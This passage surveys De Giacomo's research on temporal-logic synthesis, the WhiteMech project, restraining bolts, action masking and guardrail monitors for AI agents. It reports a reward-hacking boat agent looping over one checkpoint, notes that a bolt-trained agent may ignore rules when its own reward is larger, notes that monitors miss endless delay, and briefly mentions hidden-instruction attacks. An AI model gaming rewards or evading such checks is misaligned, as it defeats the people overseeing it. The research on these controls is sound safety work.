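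A best-effort strategy always exists, and computing one is 2EXPTIME-complete, as is ordinary synthesis. If some strategy guarantees success, the best-effort strategies are exactly the ones that do. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, point out that if the environment's moves happen to bring the goal within reach, an agent following a best-effort strategy then achieves it.

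Aminof and colleagues also explain why an engineer can't just compute a best-effort strategy for "if the assumption holds, then the goal". In their example, the Star Wars droid C-3PO loads cargo at a spaceport, where he will be taken apart if he stops while boxes are waiting. A strategy that loads nothing at the first step is certain to fail there, but it still counts as best-effort for the conditional because it would succeed in an imaginary spaceport where the assumption doesn't hold.

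The definition does not take probability into account, so an environment that pauses once a century counts as much as one that pauses every minute. Two strategies that succeed in different environments may both be best-effort, and the theory provides no way to choose between them.

### Longer tasks and new goals

Some requirements have no natural end, such as keeping a room below a certain temperature. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024; published at IJCAI 2025) extends the method to infinite traces while still using finite automata. An LTLf+ formula takes an LTLf formula Φ and states how many of the trace's beginnings must satisfy it: all (∀Φ), at least one (∃Φ), infinitely many (∀∃Φ), or all but finitely many (∃∀Φ). Combining these with "and", "or" and "not" gives exactly the expressive power of LTL. The algorithm builds an ordinary automaton for each Φ and joins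 them into one game board, and only the rule for winning becomes more complicated.

This also closes the loophole in the example. If Φ stands for the two conditions on requests and grants, the example can be written as ∃(◇¬request) → ∃Φ. The play now goes on forever, so the agent can't escape the assumption by stopping early. With the same order of moves as before, it has to wait for a pause in requests and then grant.

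Synthesis for LTLf+ remains 2EXPTIME-complete. For PPLTL+, whose formulas refer to the past with operators such as "yesterday" and "since", it is only EXPTIME-complete, even though PPLTL+ can express everything LTL can. But translating an LTLf formula into its past-based counterpart can make it exponentially longer, so the lower complexity helps only with requirements that are short when stated in terms of the past. Checking whether an LTLf+ formula can be true at all takes exponential memory in the worst case, compared with polynomial memory for LTL.

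The formula in the example uses only "all beginnings" and "at least one beginning". In *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations*, De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues (2026) study such formulas, which cover 25 of the 55 patterns in a well-known catalogue of specifications. Once they have the automaton, they solve the game in linear time. They report that synthesis was about as fast as for LTLf in experiments.

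An agent may also receive a new goal while working on an old one. Suppose the mail robot has a request waiting when its owner gives it a second task. If it computed a new strategy for both goals from scratch, the strategy would not account for the waiting request. In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026) require the new strategy to meet the old goal from the beginning and the new goal from the moment it arrives. Their program keeps the automaton for each goal in memory and moves it forward as events happen. When a goal arrives, the program builds an automaton only for that goal, combines it with the stored ones and solves the resulting game.

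They compared this with a program that rewrites the old formulas to describe what remains to be done and then builds the automaton again. Each program had an hour per test on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The tests included watering plants, driving between locations with tyres that may go flat, and counting up to a target when the environment asks for it:

| Test | Goals added with stored automata | Goals added with rewritten formulas | Average seconds per goal (stored / rewritten) |
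|---|---|---|---|
| 1 plant | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 9 / 155 |
| 10 plants | 15 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 42 / 237 |
| 8-bit counter | 19 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 15 / 41 |
| 9-bit counter | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | none |
| Tyres, 10 locations | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 16 / 37 |
| All tests | 892 of 1,230 | 692 of 1,230 | |

The comparison program was their own deliberately simple version, so the results show the value of storing automata but don't show an advantage over other people's software. The program detects conflicts between goals but doesn't select which goal to drop.

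The program can handle a counter that goes up to 255, but with one that goes up to 511, it spends the whole hour building the counter's automaton and never starts on the game. The number of states at least doubles with each extra bit. De Giacomo and colleagues say that the double exponential blowup rarely appears in practice, and they cite a newer translation that turns a planning problem's description of the world into an automaton with only a single exponential blowup. The goals still have to go through the full construction.

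## What did WhiteMech produce, and how does he think AI should be made safe?

WhiteMech, short for White-Box Self-Programming Mechanisms, was De Giacomo's project to work out how machines could program themselves while running, whenever conditions change, and how people could understand and control the result. In ordinary reactive synthesis, an engineer computes the program before the system starts.

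### The grant and its results

The European Research Council funded WhiteMech through Advanced Grant 834228, from its 2018 call. Advanced Grants go to established researchers and were then normally worth up to €2.5 million over five years. De Giacomo began the work at Sapienza in 2019, and the last reporting period listed in CORDIS's *White-Box Self-Programming Mechanisms* ended on 30 April 2025.

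If a warehouse robot's usual lift breaks down, a robot with a hand-written program can cope only if an engineer foresaw the fault. A WhiteMech robot would use its model of the building to compute a new route that still kept every safety rule, and then follow it. Because a machine that can rewrite its own program could also make it worse, the project requires, according to its website, WhiteMech, that its machines be "white-box", meaning that people can analyse and understand their behaviour at any moment and that humans oversee them.

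WhiteMech's published results are mostly theorems, algorithms and research software. They include best-effort synthesis and the work on hard safety limits described below. In *FOND planning for pure-past linear temporal logic goals* (2023), De Giacomo and his co-authors showed how to translate goals about the whole course of a plan into ordinary planning problems, which existing planners can solve. Their tool for this is Plan4Past. The University of Oxford's *White-box Self-Programming Mechanisms* page directs readers to GitHub for the project's software.

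There is less evidence of results in the three intended applications, which CORDIS's *Studying self-programmable AI devices* lists as manufacturing, smart spaces (rooms and buildings with connected devices) and business processes. CORDIS's final report describes a transfer of selected tools to applications "ranging from Business Process Management (BPM) to Smart Manufacturing", but gives no example of a factory or company that uses them, and mentions smart spaces only as an aim. In CORDIS's *Developing self-programmable AI devices*, an article based on an interview with him, De Giacomo calls the number of citations "a clear witness" of interest from industry-related fields. Citations show that other researchers read the papers, but they are not evidence that any factory runs the software.

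According to the final report, WhiteMech also shaped a 2023 manifesto on using AI in business processes, and De Giacomo's work on restraining bolts shaped part of the proposal for TAILOR, a European network of AI researchers. Both claims are plausible, but neither is an independent assessment of the project. De Giacomo co-wrote the manifesto, and TAILOR later helped to fund some of his papers.

### Restraining bolts

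In *Star Wars*, owners fit droids with restraining bolts, devices that limit them to approved behaviour. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, asked how an authority could fit one to a reinforcement learning agent that somebody else had built. (The other two authors were Marco Favorito and Patrizi. They acknowledge a different EU grant, although CORDIS counts this line of research among WhiteMech's.)

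One of their examples is a robot serving at a party. It can tell where it is and where the drinks, snacks and people are, and it earns a reward for each delivery, so it learns to take an item to anyone by the shortest path. The host wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol, but the robot can't identify guests, tell their ages or remember whom it has served.

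The traditional approach in knowledge representation would be to write down how the robot's description of the world relates to the host's. The bolt avoids this by having sensors of its own:

1. The host writes the rule in LTLf or LDLf and attaches a reward to it.
2. A program translates the rule into a deterministic finite automaton.
3. After each of the robot's actions, the bolt reads its own sensors and moves the automaton to its next state.
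4. The robot receives that state as one extra feature, and receives the extra reward when the state is accepting.
5. The robot learns in the usual way from the sum of its own rewards and the bolt's.

For a single guest who is a child, the automaton could look like this:

| State | Robot serves a soft drink | Robot serves a snack | Robot serves a beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Drink only | Snack only | Broken |
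| Drink only | Broken | Done | Broken |
| Snack only | Done | Broken | Broken |
| Done (accepting) | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Without the extra feature, the robot's situation would look the same before and after it served the drink, so it couldn't learn to fetch a snack next. The states could be numbered from 1 to 5, because the robot doesn't need any information about what they mean.

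The robot originally learned a policy that chose each action based on the state it could perceive. Now it learns one that also takes the automaton's current state into account. The main theorem is that standard learning algorithms can find an optimal policy of this form for the combined problem.

The proof makes the strong assumption that the robot's features, the automaton's state and the chosen action are enough to predict what happens next, so that the bolt's hidden features add nothing. That was reasonable in the experiment, where the guests sat in fixed places. The robot could learn never to take beer to the third table without knowing that a child was sitting there. But if guests changed seats between parties, the robot would find out that it had served beer to a child only when the automaton moved to Broken. It could still satisfy the host by giving everyone soft drinks, but if the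 host also insisted on beer for the adults, it would have to guess which guests were adults.

In the experiments, the same bolt worked on different agents. For the arcade game Breakout, the rule was to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. One agent could only move the paddle and trained for an hour, while another could also fire at the bricks and trained for five minutes on a slightly larger wall. Sapientino is a children's game in which a robot visits coloured cells on a 5-by-7 grid. A robot that could move in any direction learned in a three-minute run to visit two cells of each of the seven colours in a fixed order. Another, which had to turn before moving, learned in an hour to visit all three cells of each colour. The party robot, with two guests, took about a minute of simulation to find a policy that satisfied the host. De Giacomo and colleagues also report that the Sapientino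 agent learned ten tasks in Minecraft, but give no figures.

They chose each time limit so that the agent would always find a policy that kept the rule. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn to keep such rules, but not how reliably they would do so with less time or in a larger world. The separation between agent and bolt is probably the more important contribution. In the conference version, De Giacomo and colleagues contrast it with a 2018 method by Rodrigo Toro Icarte and others, in which the learning agent itself has to evaluate the formula.

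### An incentive, not a prohibition

De Giacomo and colleagues claim only that the agent learns to conform "as much as possible". The restraining bolt rewards the agent for conforming, but the agent may earn more reward overall by not conforming.

Suppose the party robot earns 1 for each delivery. With two guests, the host's rule allows four deliveries, so an obedient robot earns 4 plus the bolt's reward. If the robot could make 20 deliveries in the same time by ignoring the rule, the bolt's reward would have to be more than 16 (without discounting later rewards). If it were smaller, even a perfectly trained robot would ignore the host. The authority therefore needs to know roughly how large the agent's own rewards are. De Giacomo and colleagues note that finding the right scale is an important problem, but they don't address it in the paper.

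A large enough reward still doesn't prevent violations during training. To explore, the agents in these experiments picked a random action about a fifth of the time, which is one reason to train them in a simulator. There is no hard guarantee after training either. The rule may be impossible for that agent to keep, as the authors acknowledge when they write, "You can't teach pigs to fly". To prove that a finished policy obeys the rule, someone would have to write down how the agent's features relate to the bolt's, which the method was designed to avoid.

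The bolt also depends on accurate sensors and a complete rule. De Giacomo and his coauthors suggest that a commercial face-recognition service could supply the guests' ages. If the service mistook a child for an adult, the bolt would reward the robot for serving the child a beer. If the host forgot to mention a guest's nut allergy, the bolt would reward the robot for serving that guest peanuts.

### Hard limits

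Five years later, De Giacomo co-authored *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a method that removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices. The method gives each action a formula about the past, and the agent may take the action only when its formula is true. The approach was called preemptive restraining bolts in a 2023 workshop paper.

At the party, the robot may serve a drink only to a guest who hasn't already had one, and it may not serve alcohol to minors. To check this, the program only has to remember which parts of the formula were true at the previous step, not the whole evening. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the agent can still learn the best policy among those that obey the mask.

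They compared the two methods at a party with four guests, in ten runs of 4,000 episodes. The robot with a restraining bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times. The masked robot could not break them, and it learned to finish all four serving tasks sooner, probably because it had fewer actions to try.

Another test used a boat race that other researchers had designed to show how agents exploit badly chosen rewards. The boat loses 1 point per step and gains 3 for entering a checkpoint in the clockwise direction, so it can move back and forth over one checkpoint and earn a net point every two steps without completing a lap. An ordinary learning agent did this. With a mask that allowed each move only after the boat had entered the right checkpoints, the agent learned to go round the track.

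The mask's designer has to do some of the reasoning, though. In a third example, a 100-litre tank must never fill up. It can gain two litres a second while its valve is open, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The designer therefore allows the agent to open it only at 93 litres or below, so that the level reaches 99 at most. A limit of 98 would look sensible but could let the tank fill. An older technique, shielding, computes such limits automatically, but it needs a model of the environment and takes doubly exponential time in the size of the rule. Varricchione and colleagues recommend masks where the rule translates easily into conditions on actions, or where nobody has a model. Like the bolt, a mask also needs correct sensors, because it will allow a child to have beer if it registers the child as an adult.

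When an agent has a model, it can plan around the rule from the start. In *Shielded FOND* (2024), Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues study planning where an action can have several outcomes and the agent sees which one occurred. For example, a cleaning robot may scrub a tile and find it still dirty. The plan has to reach its goal and keep a safety rule at every step, such as never leaving a room before it is clean. In their experiments, reaching the goal depends on scrubbing eventually working, but the rule holds even if scrubbing never works.

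They tried three ways of giving the rule to an existing planner, and proved all three correct:

| Method | Problems solved, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| Add the rule to the goal | 31 |
| Allow no further actions once the rule has failed | 52 |
| Rule out any action that could break the rule | 47 |

With the first method, the planner wastes time extending plans that have already failed. The third examines the fewest possibilities on average, but it can add more than 17,000 definitions to the problem, and the planner spends its time evaluating them. The second adds an average of 41. All of these guarantees are about the model, so if it omits a way for the robot to leave the room, the proof doesn't cover it.

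WhiteMech partly funded both 2024 papers. They test whether agents follow rules and how fast the software runs, but not whether a person can understand the resulting policies, which was the other half of the project's aim.

### What he says in public

De Giacomo's case for this approach in the CORDIS interview starts from cost. Programs often run in circumstances their designers didn't expect, and he considers it too expensive and error-prone to have engineers list every adaptation in advance. Learned systems avoid the list, but he says that their "black-box nature" restrains their use where mistakes could harm safety or security. (The same article mentions that medicine has widely adopted generative AI, so this restraint is far from complete.)

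He wants a running system to respond to an exceptional event by computing a new reaction "with formal guarantees of correctness". This is harder than checking a program before release, because the synthesis has to finish in time to be useful. The proposal therefore depends on real problems being much easier than the doubly exponential worst case.

He doesn't reject generative AI. The article suggests future research on using it to build a mathematical model of a space such as a room, on which WhiteMech's methods would then act. People would no longer have to write the model by hand, but the robot's plan would depend on a model produced by a black box. If that model left out a glass door, the robot could follow a plan proved correct for the model and still hit the door, so a person or another system would have to check the model first.

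Neither the interview nor the project texts contain a statement from him about catastrophic risk from AI or government regulation.

### Agents in business processes

In 2026, De Giacomo signed a manifesto, *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), that sets out a more detailed position on AI agents in companies. Many of these agents are built on large language models. The manifesto grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany and has 18 authors, including people at IBM, SAP and Meta, so one can't tell which of its ideas are his.

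The authors want organisations to give each agent a frame, a set of rules within which it can make its own decisions. In a conventional process, an agent that has to reject students' late assignments would look up the student, record the details and then send an email. A frame might only forbid it to delete a rejected assignment without telling the student, and leave the rest to the agent. The authors also want agents to be able to explain their decisions, act on conversations with people and other agents, and modify their own behaviour.

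They hold that language models alone are not enough for this, and call for formal foundations that give guarantees. They acknowledge that attackers can hide instructions in a document that an agent reads, and that nobody has a complete defence, although a frame can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can access. It is also unclear who is liable if an agent causes harm after its behaviour has drifted from the original design, and they want researchers to work this out in line with laws such as the EU's AI Act. Another open question they list is when an agent should hand control back to a person. Human oversight was already one of WhiteMech's aims when it began seven years earlier.

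A month later, *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) supplied some of the mathematics. In its example, an expense handler should make sure that travellers' well-documented claims are eventually approved. The handler's guardrail is the set of all strategies that serve this goal within the rules of the process. A monitor raises an alarm when no strategy in the set could have produced the handler's behaviour. If the handler rejects a well-documented claim as insufficient, the monitor can identify that decision as the breach. Building the monitor takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, but running it takes time proportional to the length of the history it checks.

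Unlike a mask, this kind of guardrail detects a breach after the agent has acted. It also can't detect endless delay. If the handler never assesses the claim, the monitor reports no breach, because after any finite wait the handler could still approve it. To detect such a delay, the company would have to replace "eventually" with a deadline.
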